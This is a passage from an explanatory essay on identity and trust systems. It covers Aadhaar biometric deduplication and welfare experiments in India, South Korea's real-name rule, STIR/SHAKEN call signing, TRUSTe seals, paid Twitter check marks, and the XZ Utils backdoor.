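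An error rate low enough for checking a person against one record can be far too high for deduplication, which compares each new applicant with everyone already enrolled. If two strangers match one time in 10,000, a thief who tries someone else's ID number will almost certainly fail, but a new applicant compared with a billion people would match about 100,000 of them.

### How errors grow with the database

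Suppose the false-match rate is much better, at one in a billion per comparison. If *N* people have enrolled, the false-match rate is *p*, and errors are independent, the chance that a new applicant falsely matches at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−*Np*)

If a biometric system has a one-in-a-billion chance of wrongly matching any two people, the chance that it wrongly matches a new applicant to someone already enrolled is 0.1 per cent with a million people enrolled. With a billion enrolled, the chance is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. Aadhaar enrolled over a million people a day at its peak, so at that rate it would have wrongly flagged some 630,000 of them daily as duplicates. Reducing the chance to 1 per cent would require a false-match rate of about one in 100 billion. World, a private project that scans irises to limit people to one account each, also becomes more likely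 to wrongly flag new applicants as it enrols more people.

Irises can meet this standard under good conditions. Daugman (2005), in *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons*, compared every pair among 632,500 iris images from border crossings in the Middle East and found a false-match rate below one in 200 billion at reasonable thresholds. Automatic iris recognition, which Daugman invented, is also fast. In *600 million citizens of India are now enrolled with biometric ID*, Daugman (2014) calculated that checking a million new people a day against Aadhaar's 600 million records took 600 trillion comparisons a day. One ordinary processor core could do several million a second.

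Combining traits also reduces false matches. Suppose fingerprints falsely match one time in a billion, and the system also requires a match on a poor iris test that falsely matches one time in 1,000. If the two errors are independent, both happen only once in a trillion comparisons, and the chance of a false match against a billion people drops from 63 per cent to 0.1 per cent. But someone who really is enrolling twice goes undetected if either test misses the match. If each test misses 1 per cent of true duplicates, the pair misses almost 2 per cent. Designers reduce this trade-off by adding up the scores instead of requiring a match on each trait, and by giving more weight to the clearer images. An official answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, cites this advantage of combined scores as a reason for collecting both fingerprints and irises.

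People review the remaining matches. A reviewer can dismiss a match between a woman of 60 and a man of 25 in seconds. Review also matters because many people who did enrol twice did so innocently. An official quoted in Deccan Herald's *Enrolment failure rate minimal* estimated that only about 10 per cent of those rejected for enrolling twice were trying to cheat. The others had often heard they would get their number sooner if they applied again.

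### How well has Aadhaar told people apart?

UIDAI (2012) announced that its system caught 99.965 per cent of duplicates in a test on a database of 84 million people. Slides by Nadhamuni, UIDAI's head of technology, put the share of new applicants wrongly flagged as duplicates at 0.057 per cent. At a million enrolments a day, that is 570 people, which reviewers could manage. But the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, pointed out that this rate rises as more people enrol. At the same settings, it would have reached about 0.8 per cent, or 8,000 people a day, once the database held 1.2 billion people.

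The figure for missed duplicates was probably too optimistic. According to Nadhamuni's slides, the duplicates in the test seemed to have better images than the population as a whole. India's national auditor, the CAG, later reported that UIDAI had cancelled more than 475,000 numbers as duplicates by November 2019. If the system missed only 0.035 per cent of duplicates, people would have had to make more than 1.3 billion attempts to enrol twice for that many to get through, about one for every person in India. The auditor blamed flaws in deduplication as well as faulty biometrics and documents, and found cases in which different residents had received numbers with the same biometric data.

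Koner and colleagues report newer, less favourable figures. UIDAI built their system to compete with the three commercial ones it was using, and they tested it on the records of 220 million people sampled from the database. For adults, it missed 0.3 per cent of duplicates and wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of newcomers. The full database has 1.55 billion records, partly because UIDAI doesn't delete those of people who have died. If the rate of false flags grew in proportion to the number of records, it would reach about 3.5 per cent, so UIDAI would need a stricter threshold or many reviewers. UIDAI began rolling out a home-grown deduplication platform in February 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UIDAI rolls out home-grown biometric deduplication platform, ID document verification*.

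Cheats have also evaded the comparison by enrolling with their toes or the middle joints of their fingers, whose prints match nothing in the database. UIDAI's software now checks for both. Others have tried printed irises and artificial eyeballs.

For most adults in India, a second Aadhaar number is now hard to get. The 475,000 duplicates that UIDAI cancelled amount to less than 0.04 per cent of the 1.29 billion numbers it had issued by March 2021. The true number of duplicates is certainly higher, since UIDAI can cancel only those it finds. But neither PGP nor Keybase even tried to limit people to one identity, and Keybase could not keep bots out when money was at stake.

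An Aadhaar number proves rather little else about its holder. The law reserves Aadhaar for residents, yet the CAG found that UIDAI took applicants' word that they lived in India. UIDAI had also given numbers to children under five based on their parents' biometrics, which doesn't show that a child has only one number. In November 2026 a central government minister, Rajiv Ranjan Singh, suggested paying benefits on the basis of a biometric check and a voter ID number instead of an Aadhaar card. His reason was that the cards are so easy to get that their reliability is in doubt (Moneycontrol Hindi, 2026).

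### Who fails the fingerprint check?

Most Indians encounter Aadhaar as one-to-one matching. UIDAI handled around 100 million checks a day in September 2026 and was preparing for up to 300 million, according to IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026). More than 3,100 benefit schemes use these checks. Most checks involve a single fingerprint or a face, so the person lacks the protection of the ten fingerprints and two iris scans that made deduplication workable.

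In 2018 the head of UIDAI told India's Supreme Court that 12 per cent of checks for government services failed. Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent* puts the 2013 rate at 3.6 per cent and reports that checks by private firms such as banks had since become more reliable. Daugman had quoted a failure rate of 0.044 per cent from operational tests. Some of the gap may come from network faults, broken readers and mistyped details rather than from the biometrics themselves. The CAG found that UIDAI had no system for analysing why checks failed, so UIDAI couldn't say how much.

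An average failure rate also doesn't show who is failing. If the 12 per cent of failures fell at random, someone who tried three times would fail every time in fewer than two cases in a thousand (0.12³ ≈ 0.0017), and the problem would be a nuisance. But if 12 per cent of people had fingerprints that never worked, they would fail at every attempt, every month. The actual pattern is somewhere between the two, and some people are more likely to fail than others. Koner and colleagues write that a significant share of the people who most depend on the system are manual labourers with worn, cut or bruised fingers, which makes them more likely to fail than the officials who designed it.

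In July 2025, members of parliament from several parties warned that failed scans were still keeping people from food rations and public work, according to Biometric Update's *High rates of Aadhaar biometric verification failure leads to UIDAI scrutiny*. They mentioned labourers' worn fingerprints and changes in old people's irises. The claim about irises is less well supported. An American study of millions of images, cited by Daugman, found no widespread ageing of the iris, although a small percentage of people did become harder to recognise. A year later, another parliamentary committee reported failures among elderly people and manual labourers, according to Joseph's *Modernisation of Public Distribution System* (2026).

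UIDAI has added alternatives, including face recognition and codes sent by text message. The Ministry of Electronics and IT's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (2026) lists these measures and the causes of failure but gives no failure rate, so it is hard to tell how much the measures have helped.

### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

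The best evidence that biometric checks can help the poor comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, before welfare schemes there used Aadhaar. In *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) studied two programmes. One guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year, and the other pays small pensions to old people, widows and disabled people.

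The work programme lost money because local officials could file false reports. If a worker earned 100 rupees, the official could report 150, pay her 90 and keep 60. He could also report work by people who had done none, or who didn't exist. Workers were supposed to collect their wages at a post office, but many handed their papers to the official, who withdrew the money and distributed it in the village.

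The state replaced the earlier system with smartcards that stored each person's fingerprints. A local woman employed through a bank brought cash to the village. A worker collecting cash put her card into a small machine, which selected one of her ten fingers at random, checked its print against the card and printed a receipt.

Muralidharan and colleagues persuaded the government to decide by lottery which areas would get the cards first. They compared 112 subdistricts that got them early with 45 that had to wait more than two years. These areas had about 19 million inhabitants, and the economists surveyed thousands of households in 880 villages. After two years, only about half of payments in the early areas used the new system. The comparison still includes everyone in those areas, so it measures the effect of a government's decision to introduce such a system, including its imperfect execution.

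- Workers spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment, a fall of 20 per cent, and got their money about six to ten days sooner.
- Households earned 24 per cent more from the programme, although the government spent no more on it. Losses between the government and the workers fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41 per cent. In other words, about 31 of every 100 rupees went missing in the comparison areas and about 18 in the early ones.
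- Losses from pensions, which had been much smaller, fell by 2.8 percentage points, or 47 per cent.
- The share of households that got any work rose by 7.1 percentage points, from 42 per cent. Officials could no longer so easily claim wages in the names of people who had done nothing, and they seem to have responded by providing more real work.

The economists found no sign that poorer or more vulnerable groups lost out, and about nine in ten people who had used the cards preferred the new system. It cost about $4 million to run for the work programme and reduced losses by an estimated $38.5 million a year. That money went to workers instead of officials, so it wasn't a saving for the government.

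The fingerprints were responsible for only part of this. Payments became faster in villages that switched to the new system, whether or not a worker had a card, so the banks and the women who handed out the cash were responsible for the speed. Losses, however, fell only among people who had cards. The lottery did not decide who within a village got a card, so this breakdown is weaker evidence than the main results, but it fits the way the fraud worked, since an official can't easily collect a worker's wages if the machine requires her fingerprint.

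### Ration shops in Jharkhand

The same three economists got a much worse result in Jharkhand, a poorer state in the east. They studied the system that sells heavily subsidised grain to poor households through private shops. From 2016, the state required a member of each household to pass an Aadhaar fingerprint check at the shop. The economists again had the government choose by lottery where the requirement would start, this time among 132 subdistricts with about 15 million beneficiaries.

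In the first version of their paper, from 2020, they reported that the fingerprint requirement alone did not measurably reduce losses and made collecting grain slightly more costly for the average household. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10 per cent less than similar households in the comparison areas.

In mid-2017 the state began to use the records from the fingerprint machines. If a shop had received ten tonnes of grain and recorded sales of seven, officials assumed it still had three and sent it three tonnes less the next time. Many dealers no longer had the leftover grain, presumably because they had sold it on the side. Losses fell sharply, but so did the grain families received, because dealers with short deliveries passed on part of the shortage to their customers. The economists estimated that between a fifth and a third of the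 reduction came out of genuine beneficiaries' rations. The state suspended the policy after a few months of complaints.

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports that corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point.

*Balancing corruption and exclusion*, by the economist Jean Drèze and several colleagues in Ideas for India, objected that the researchers' newspaper articles and other summaries gave the impression of experimental evidence that Aadhaar checks had reduced losses, when the study "does nothing of the sort". They were right about the experiment. The lottery decided where the fingerprint checks started, and those alone did not measurably reduce losses. The new delivery rule began across the whole state at about the same time, so there was no unaffected group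 to compare with. Still, it would be surprising if losses didn't fall when the state sent less grain to shops that couldn't account for what they had. The experiment gives better evidence of the harm done by the fingerprint requirement than of the later savings.

### Why did the two states get different results?

A fingerprint reader in a ration shop shows that a customer was there, but not how much grain she received. If the dealer records 25 kilos and gives her 22, her fingerprint makes his false record look more convincing. In Andhra Pradesh, much of the fraud consisted of claiming wages in other people's names, which a fingerprint check makes harder. In Jharkhand, dealers could still cheat customers who had correctly identified themselves.

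In Andhra Pradesh, workers also got their cash sooner and in their own village, from someone other than the official who used to hold their papers. Even those who had trouble with their cards were saved a trip to the post office. Jharkhand kept the same shops and dealers and added a biometric check at the counter.

Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand treated people without the new ID differently. Andhra Pradesh didn't switch a village to the new system until at least 40 per cent of beneficiaries there had enrolled, and the bank's agents still paid everyone else in cash against a paper list. Muralidharan and colleagues had worried that this would ruin the results, because fake workers could stay on the paper list, but losses still fell by 41 per cent. Jharkhand was stricter with households that had no linked number, yet its fingerprint checks did not reduce losses.

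The quality of the administration probably matters too, though its effect is harder to isolate. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* acknowledges that Andhra Pradesh was better run than many Indian states and put a lot of political effort into the project. The experiment also took place in districts where the first attempt had failed, after officials had solved most of the practical problems elsewhere. Other governments may not get the same results from the same machines. In a later essay on both states, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar make building in safeguards the first of their five recommendations.

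### Exclusion before the check

Biometric ID systems can exclude people before any fingerprint check. Uganda began mass enrolment for a biometric national ID in 2014 and later required it for many services, including a monthly cash grant for people aged 80 and over. In *Chased Away and Left to Die* (2021), New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice and two Ugandan organisations estimated that up to a third of adults still had no card. Some old people could not get to a registration office. Others had a card with the wrong date of birth, which made them officially too young for the grant.

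Better matching software would not have helped people whose ID cards had the wrong date of birth. Many old Ugandans had no birth certificate to correct it with. Before the ID became compulsory, neighbours and local officials could often vouch for people who were plainly old, but afterwards a clerk's typing error counted for more than their word.

Indian officials struck off 68 million ration cards between 2013 and 2025, Joseph reports, and the parliamentary committee credited this with improving the targeting of subsidies. Some of those cards were surely fake or belonged to dead people, but the total doesn't show how many belonged to eligible people who failed to complete the paperwork. The same committee found that the scheme could take in another 7.9 million people before reaching its legal ceiling, and asked for a drive to find eligible households that had been left out.

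### What happens when someone steals fingerprints?

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management discovered that hackers had taken background-check files on 21.5 million people, including the fingerprints of about 5.6 million. The agency could offer victims credit monitoring, and they could change their passwords, but they could not replace their fingerprints. Officials said at the time that the opportunities to misuse the prints were limited, but conceded that this might change as technology improved. A victim who was 30 at the time may have to live with that risk for another 50 years.

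A stolen fingerprint is less immediately useful than a stolen private key. A thief with Bea's PGP key can sign as her from anywhere, but to use her fingerprint he has to make a copy that fools a scanner or find a way to feed the image into the system behind it. UIDAI's engineers train their software on fakes made of silicone, latex, wax, wood glue and other materials they have come across in practice. Koner and colleagues report that, on the scanners used for enrolment, the software catches 99.5 per cent of fakes and wrongly rejects one live finger in 200. Because the fingerprint will stay the same, the defence has to keep improving for as long as the victim lives.

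Deduplication makes such a theft more damaging. For one-to-one matching, a system can keep the fingerprint on a card in the owner's pocket, as Andhra Pradesh's payment machines did, so a thief has to steal the cards one by one. To check whether Lakshmi has enrolled before, though, the system must search everyone's templates, so somebody has to hold them all. UIDAI encrypts the data and tells services only whether a person matched. But Joy reports in *Parliament panel urges UIDAI to review data security breach* that the Indian parliament's Public Accounts Committee asked UIDAI in July 2025 for a scientific review of its central database after reports of a data breach. If a database like this leaked, over a billion people would be in the same position as the American employees.

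### Fallbacks, and the cost of having no ID

Aadhaar's defenders reply that nobody should go hungry because a scan failed. Under the Aadhaar Act of 2016, officials may not refuse a benefit to an eligible person because she has no number or can't pass the check, and must accept other identification. Governments keep adding such procedures. In August 2026, officials in the Latur district of Maharashtra described a special process to let elderly farmers whose fingerprints could not be recorded benefit from a debt-relief scheme (Gajbhiye, *Latur*). In October, India's social justice ministry announced that people could receive its benefits without Aadhaar, according to Patrika's *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ* (2026).

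These announcements are welcome, but they came ten years after the law that was supposed to make them unnecessary. A right to use other papers does little good if the man at the counter doesn't know about it or finds it easier to send Lakshmi home. Dishonest dealers may profit from a failed scan if they can keep the grain and blame the machine. A fallback has to be easy enough for an old woman to use alone, which also makes it easier for cheats, much as any way of recovering a lost key can help a thief. Andhra Pradesh's experience suggests that governments can be fairly generous with fallbacks.

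The defenders' better argument is that many poor Indians previously had no ID that officials would accept. Manmohan Singh, the prime minister when Aadhaar started, said its purpose was "to give the poor an identity". Only 4.2 per cent of Indians had a passport and one in 12 had a bank card, according to Daugman, and hundreds of millions had no official ID at all. In Delhi alone, 56,000 homeless people applied for Aadhaar so that they could open bank accounts and stop robbers from taking their money while they slept on the pavement. Daugman was not a neutral observer, because the system used his algorithms, but it's difficult to see what those people would have gained by waiting for a perfect one. Weak identification also harms people who aren't counted in the statistics on failed scans. Under the old paper system, nearly a third of the wages meant for poor workers in Andhra Pradesh's comparison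 areas disappeared.

This is a good argument for offering people an ID, but a much weaker one for cutting off those who don't have it or can't get it to work. In September 2026 the Indian government said it would disable 15.8 million "inactive" ration cards from October and give their holders three months to reactivate them through an electronic identity check, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026). An inactive card may belong to someone who has died, someone who no longer needs cheap grain, or someone whose fingerprint stopped working. Andhra Pradesh kept paying people while it sorted out their enrolment, but these cardholders will have to pass the check before they can use their cards again.

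## Does proving who people are make them behave better?

India has shown that a government can enrol more than a billion people in an ID system. Many plans for trust online assume that people will behave better if others can find out who they are. South Korea required identification on its largest websites from 2007 to 2012, and the United States has required something similar for phone calls since 2021. Because both were compulsory, the results don't depend on who chose to sign up.

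Knowing who someone is can deter misconduct, but mainly where somebody notices, traces and punishes it. Under South Korea's real-name rule, swearing became somewhat less common on one forum, but abuse didn't clearly fall overall. Americans still get more than four billion automated calls a month despite caller ID authentication. Privacy seals for websites and Twitter's paid check marks even attracted some of the people they were supposed to screen out.

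### How a name could deter a cheat

Suppose Mart Tamm is thinking of keeping Anna's €1,000 deposit. His identity card makes this riskier for him only if Anna reports him, the police connect her report to him, and a court then makes him pay. If he cares only about money, he will behave when

chance of a report × chance that police trace him × chance of punishment × penalty > gain

The table shows what Tamm can expect to lose by cheating if half of all victims report such a fraud and the penalty is €10,000.

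| | Courts punish 5% of those traced | Courts punish 50% of those traced |
|---|---|---|
| Police trace 20% of offenders | €50 | €500 |
| Police trace 90% of offenders | €225 | €2,250 |

In a made-up example, an identity card raises the chance of tracing a cheat from 20 to 90 per cent. If courts rarely punish anyone, he still expects to lose only €225, which is less than he gains by cheating. Stricter courts without the card wouldn't stop him either, so deterring him would take both.

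The calculation leaves out conscience and shame. Tamm might hate for his neighbours to know what he did, even if no court ever hears of it. The calculation also applies only if he stops to make it, and people writing angry comments may not.

### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea's real-name rule took effect in July 2007 with support from both main parties, after several celebrities had killed themselves, allegedly because of malicious comments (Lee, 2012, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*). Legislators expected people to be more careful if they knew the authorities could identify them. According to the Constitutional Court of Korea's ruling that later struck the rule down, *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2*, users typically gave their name and resident registration number before posting, and the site had a credit-rating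 agency check them. They could still post under a nickname. The rule covered 35 sites in 2007 and 153 in 2009, after the government had extended it to every site with more than 100,000 daily users.

The most detailed measurements come from Cho and Kim's *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*. They collected about two million posts from a popular political forum where people used nicknames, and searched them for 34 swear words. The share of posts containing at least one fell from 5.16 per cent in the 60 days before the rule to 3.71 per cent in the 60 days after, a drop of more than a quarter. The share had risen over the same months of the previous year, so the season doesn't explain the drop. On a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names, the share barely moved (4.66 per cent before, 4.71 per cent after).

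So the rule probably had some effect on how people wrote. But over six months the nickname forum grew so much that the number of posts with swear words rose from 1,025 to 1,351 a month, even though their share fell. The people the rule was aimed at also don't seem to have changed much. Cho and Kim looked at 199 people who had sworn on the forum in the month before the rule, and about 32 per cent of them swore again in the month after, compared with 30 per cent of a similar group a year earlier.

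The newspaper forum also gives some indication of how shame affects behaviour, because its users posted under their real names. They swore nearly as often as users of the nickname forum, but slanderous expressions, such as vulgar nicknames for politicians, appeared in 19 per cent of their posts, compared with 31 per cent on the nickname forum. Cho and Kim acknowledge that this difference may exist because politer people preferred the newspaper.

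Evidence from two sites is limited, and a list of swear words doesn't catch politely worded lies. Most large Korean sites also checked identities at sign-up before 2007, so the rule may have changed users' beliefs more than the information sites held about them. Other assessments were mostly less favourable. Poynter (2012) relayed a report that the Korean regulator's own study found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9 per cent. *Identifying the Problem* (2009), an article in a Korean law journal, called the system relatively ineffective against online libel, while *Freedom of expression and the verification of identity policy in Korea* (2012) judged it a partial success that had kept public support.

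### The theft and the court's ruling

Korean sites had to keep the identity data for as long as a post stayed up and for six months after it came down. In July 2011 hackers stole the personal information of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two popular services, in a country of about 50 million people. A month later, Index on Censorship (2011) reported that the stolen data included names, mobile numbers and email addresses, and that the government planned to scrap the real-name system. The two services would probably have collected much of this information without the rule, but the rule made it harder for any large site to avoid holding such data.

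In August 2012, before the government had dropped the identity-check rule, all eight judges of South Korea's Constitutional Court voted to strike it down. They accepted the rule's aim but thought there were better ways to achieve it. Police could often find an abuser through his computer's internet address, and someone determined to hide could get past the identity check by typing in another person's name and number. Sites could already remove illegal posts, and courts could already punish the people who wrote them. The court thought enforcing those laws properly would deter people more effectively than checking everybody's identity.

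The judges also found that the rule silenced people who had done nothing wrong. Many users didn't know exactly what the law prohibited, so they might say nothing. Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number could not post at all on sites that relied on it. Koreans could avoid the rule by using foreign websites or social networks. The judges found no evidence in the regulator's own research that insults and defamation had fallen significantly, so they saw little public benefit to weigh against these harms.

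In 2021 the court struck down a similar requirement for news sites during elections (Election Judgments, *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns*, 2021). But it later upheld one for message boards run by public institutions, by five votes to four, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

After the rule ended, Naver and Kakao, the biggest Korean services, still verified users by phone at sign-up, ETNews reported, so ending it did not make Koreans anonymous. Police cases of online defamation and insult still rose from 4,752 in 2009 to 16,633 in 2019, according to Asia Economy's *Can 'Malicious Comments' Really Disappear?*. Some of that rise may be because victims became more willing to complain, and it doesn't show that abolishing the rule made things worse. But it suggests that plenty of Koreans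 will insult people from accounts that the police can trace.

Perhaps anonymity was never the main cause of online aggression. Asia Economy's *Could Anonymous Users Cause Malicious Commenters?* describes a study of about 8,000 internet users that found only a weak link between the two. The study's explanation was that a hostile minority is much more visible online than elsewhere.

### Signed phone calls

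A robocall is an automated call that plays a recorded message. Some are useful, such as pharmacy reminders, but scammers also make them, often "spoofing" the number on the screen so that the call seems to come from a bank. In 2021 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, began requiring phone companies to sign calls under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The system was supposed to deter spoofing and make illegal calls easier to trace.

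The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules, explains the system. The caller's phone company signs a short statement containing the caller's number and sends it along with the call. The recipient's company checks the signature. The statement also contains a grade:

- A means that the company knows its customer and has verified that the customer may use the number.
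- B means that it knows the customer but hasn't verified the number.
- C usually means that it has no relationship with the caller, for instance because the call came from abroad.

Even an accurate A grade shows only that the caller has a right to use the number, so a scammer who rents a number in the usual way can get an A. The grade may also be wrong, because the phone company gives it to its own paying customer.

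Both happen often. Numeracle, a company that sells caller verification, told the FCC that 48 per cent of illegal calls carried an A. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half carried an A or a B. An industry group that traces suspicious calls to their source found that the originating company had signed the call in 65 per cent of its 2025 cases, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*. Only about 75 of the traces involved a spoofed number with an A, so many of these callers may have had real numbers and no need to spoof.

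The grades do carry some information. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which uses data from hundreds of phone companies that run its software, reports that 1.6 per cent of calls with an A were robocalls, compared with 7.8 per cent of those with a C. But A is by far the most common grade. For every 100,000 calls these companies receive, the figures imply about 540 robocalls with an A, 220 with a B and 620 with a C, so nearly two-fifths of the graded robocalls had the best grade. Blocking every call with a C would stop about 620 robocalls, but also about 7,400 other calls.

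STIR/SHAKEN is also less complete than the Korean rule was. Only 54.8 per cent of calls in the same data arrived with a signature, and that was a record high. The system works only on internet-based phone networks, and older equipment can lose the signature.

The number of robocalls has changed little. Americans received 4.6 billion in February 2021, just before the requirement took effect (Morris, 2021, *Robocalls spike to pre-pandemic levels*), and 4.35 billion in July 2026, according to data from the same call-blocking company (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). Because February is a short month, the daily average fell by more than these totals suggest, from about 160 million to 139 million. The total of 48.7 billion over the previous 12 months was the lowest for any such period since September 2022, but monthly volume had risen by more than 15 per cent since October 2025. Telemarketing and suspected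 scams made up nearly half of the July calls.

These totals don't show how much difference STIR/SHAKEN made, because some of the decline might have happened without signatures, and some illegal calls might have increased without them. STIR/SHAKEN didn't end the problem, though. People who fell for a scam call between January and June 2026 lost $3,973 each on average, according to WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026).

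The companies responsible are often not hard to identify. Another firm told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80 per cent of the illegal calls it had analysed. But phone companies earn money by carrying calls, including illegal ones, and the body that controls signing rights has seldom revoked them. It told the FCC that the only companies whose rights it had permanently revoked on its own initiative were those that failed to pay their fees or report their revenue. It had also revoked some companies' rights after the FCC took action, and said that others had corrected their behaviour after complaints. In terms of Tamm's calculation, signatures raised the chance of tracing an offender, but the chance of punishment stayed low.

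### Why dishonest websites bought privacy seals

In the late 1990s, websites began displaying seals from organisations such as TRUSTe to reassure visitors about their privacy. A site paid TRUSTe a fee, published a privacy policy and agreed to follow TRUSTe's rules. The economist Benjamin Edelman tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than those without it. He compared TRUSTe's list with tests by SiteAdvisor, a company whose software downloaded programs from websites to check for spyware and gave the sites fresh email addresses to see how much spam arrived.

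In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Edelman reported that sites certified by TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as other sites. He found that 5.4 per cent of them failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5 per cent of other sites.

Adverse selection means that an offer attracts the people its provider least wants. For example, people who expect to fall ill are keener to buy health insurance. A well-known bookshop gains little from a privacy seal because its customers already trust it, while an unknown site that wants email addresses for a spam list may gain a lot. If the certifier doesn't check carefully, both can get the seal, but the unknown site has more reason to apply.

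By Edelman's percentages, there were 5.4 bad sites for every 94.6 good ones among certified sites, a ratio of 0.057, and 2.5 for every 97.5 among the others, a ratio of 0.026. A bad site was therefore about 2.2 times as likely as a good one to have the seal. If TRUSTe had rejected nine in ten of the bad sites it certified, only about 0.6 per cent of its sites would have been bad, and the seal would have been quite a useful sign of a good site.

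Lax checking is a better explanation for the poor record of TRUSTe-certified sites than the possibility that sites that pay for a seal are more commercial and so have more opportunities to send spam. Edelman found that sites with a seal from BBBOnLine, a rival that checked businesses more strictly, were slightly more trustworthy than average. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

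### Twitter's paid check marks

Until November 2022, a blue check mark on Twitter meant the company had confirmed that the account belonged to the politician, journalist or firm it claimed to represent. Elon Musk, who had just bought Twitter, then began selling the mark for $8 a month. He argued that the fee would make large numbers of fake accounts too expensive to run.

He had a point about large numbers, since ten thousand accounts with check marks would cost $80,000 a month. But an impostor needs only one, and at first the mark proved only that somebody had paid. Within a day or so, an account with a check mark posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. Lilly apologised for the confusion, and its share price fell by about 4 per cent the next day. Other drug companies' shares also fell, so the fake tweet may not have been the cause.

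Twitter stopped selling check marks after two days. It resumed in December with a phone number requirement and a review of accounts, then removed the old marks in April 2023. The new checks made crude impersonation harder, but readers still couldn't tell from a mark whether an account was reliable. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, studied 250 widely shared posts that spread false or unsubstantiated claims in the first week of the Israel–Hamas war in October 2023. Accounts with check marks had written 74 per cent of them.

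Adverse selection may explain part of this, since people who want a large audience for false claims have good reason to pay. But Twitter also showed paying users' posts to more people, which would have put those posts among the most shared even if paying users lied no more than anyone else. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million, partly because users could buy a "verified" status without the company meaningfully checking who they were.

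### A contributor with a good record

A long record of good behaviour is usually better evidence of trustworthiness than a name or a fee, but Jia Tan built such a record before planting the XZ Utils backdoor in 2024. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same person or group, had complained that the original maintainer was too slow and pressed him to share control.

The XZ Utils project never checked Jia Tan's passport, and it isn't clear that doing so would have helped. Many security researchers suspected that a government was behind the account, and a government could have supplied a convincing passport. The bigger difficulty was noticing the misconduct, because identity checks can't deter someone who expects never to be caught. Andres Freund found the backdoor after it slowed his logins by about half a second. Without that delay, it might have spread to many computers.

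### When penalties follow

Speed cameras are a good example of identification that works. Cars had carried number plates for decades, but drivers still sped when no police officer was watching. A camera detects the offence and records the plate, which usually leads to a fine. Without plates, the cameras would be of little use. A 2010 Cochrane review by Wilson and colleagues found that crashes causing death or serious injury fell by between 11 and 44 per cent near cameras in the studies it examined. The weaker studies may have overstated the effect, but nearly all the studies found a reduction.

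Identification also helps investigators afterward. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in a primary. Lingo Telecom had given 3,978 of these calls an A, although the number was spoofed. The false grade didn't protect the people who answered, but the company's signature helped investigators see who had let the calls onto the network, and they named the source within about two weeks. Lingo paid a $1 million penalty, and the FCC fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. A jury later acquitted him of criminal charges, so even quick identification doesn't guarantee a conviction.

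Large phone companies, which have reputations to lose and are easy for regulators to find, seem to have responded to the signing requirement. TNS (2023), which sells call-screening services, reported that the seven largest American carriers originated 2 per cent of unwanted robocalls in the first half of 2023, down from 8 per cent a year earlier, and credited the drop to progress with STIR/SHAKEN, the call-signing standard. Some robocallers may have moved to smaller companies, in which case the big carriers' customers benefited less than the figure suggests.

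The FCC has begun to punish the smaller companies too. In November 2026 it effectively cut eight of them off from American phone networks for ignoring requests to help trace suspicious calls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*). It had removed more than 1,400 companies from its database of permitted providers since January 2025. Removal threatens a phone company much more than a bad grade does, and its full effect may not yet show in the call volumes.

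The effect of an FCC ban will depend on whether the owners can come back under a new company. The tracing group identified 30 or more new companies a month in 2025, and some firms had registered with the FCC under stolen identities. An owner can keep making money despite the bans if registering a new company costs less than he earns from it before the FCC bans it. The FCC has therefore proposed that phone companies check the owners of the firms whose calls they carry, including their government IDs and any other companies they have run.

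## Where has one technology worked, and what was different?

Signing phone calls hasn't stopped robocalls, but signatures have worked very well on the web. In 2015, fewer than half of the pages people opened in Chrome came over an encrypted connection. By 2020, nearly all did. Almost every working-age Swede has a BankID, a digital identity issued by a bank. More than a billion people use encrypted messaging apps without having to manage encryption keys.

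Looking only at failures can lead to the wrong explanation for them. WhatsApp has succeeded while depending on one company, so Keybase's dependence on one company's server may not be enough to explain its decline. Successes are also easy to overlook. Let's Encrypt (2025), a non-profit service that gives websites free certificates, worries that people will take it for granted because they hardly have to think about it. Nobody has a full list of attempts to fix trust online, so nobody can calculate what share failed.

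In the cases that worked, ordinary users had to do very little, and large organisations had their own reasons to spread the technology. Anna can't use any of these systems to find out whether a stranger is honest.

### How a browser checks a website

When Anna opens the rental site in a café, her browser must check that it has reached the site and not somebody who controls the café's wifi. The site sends a certificate, a credential containing its domain name (such as example.com), its public key and the signature of a certificate authority. The authority is the issuer, the site is the holder and the browser is the verifier. The browser checks the signature against a list of authorities its maker trusts. The site then proves it has the matching private key, and the two set up an encrypted connection, known as HTTPS.

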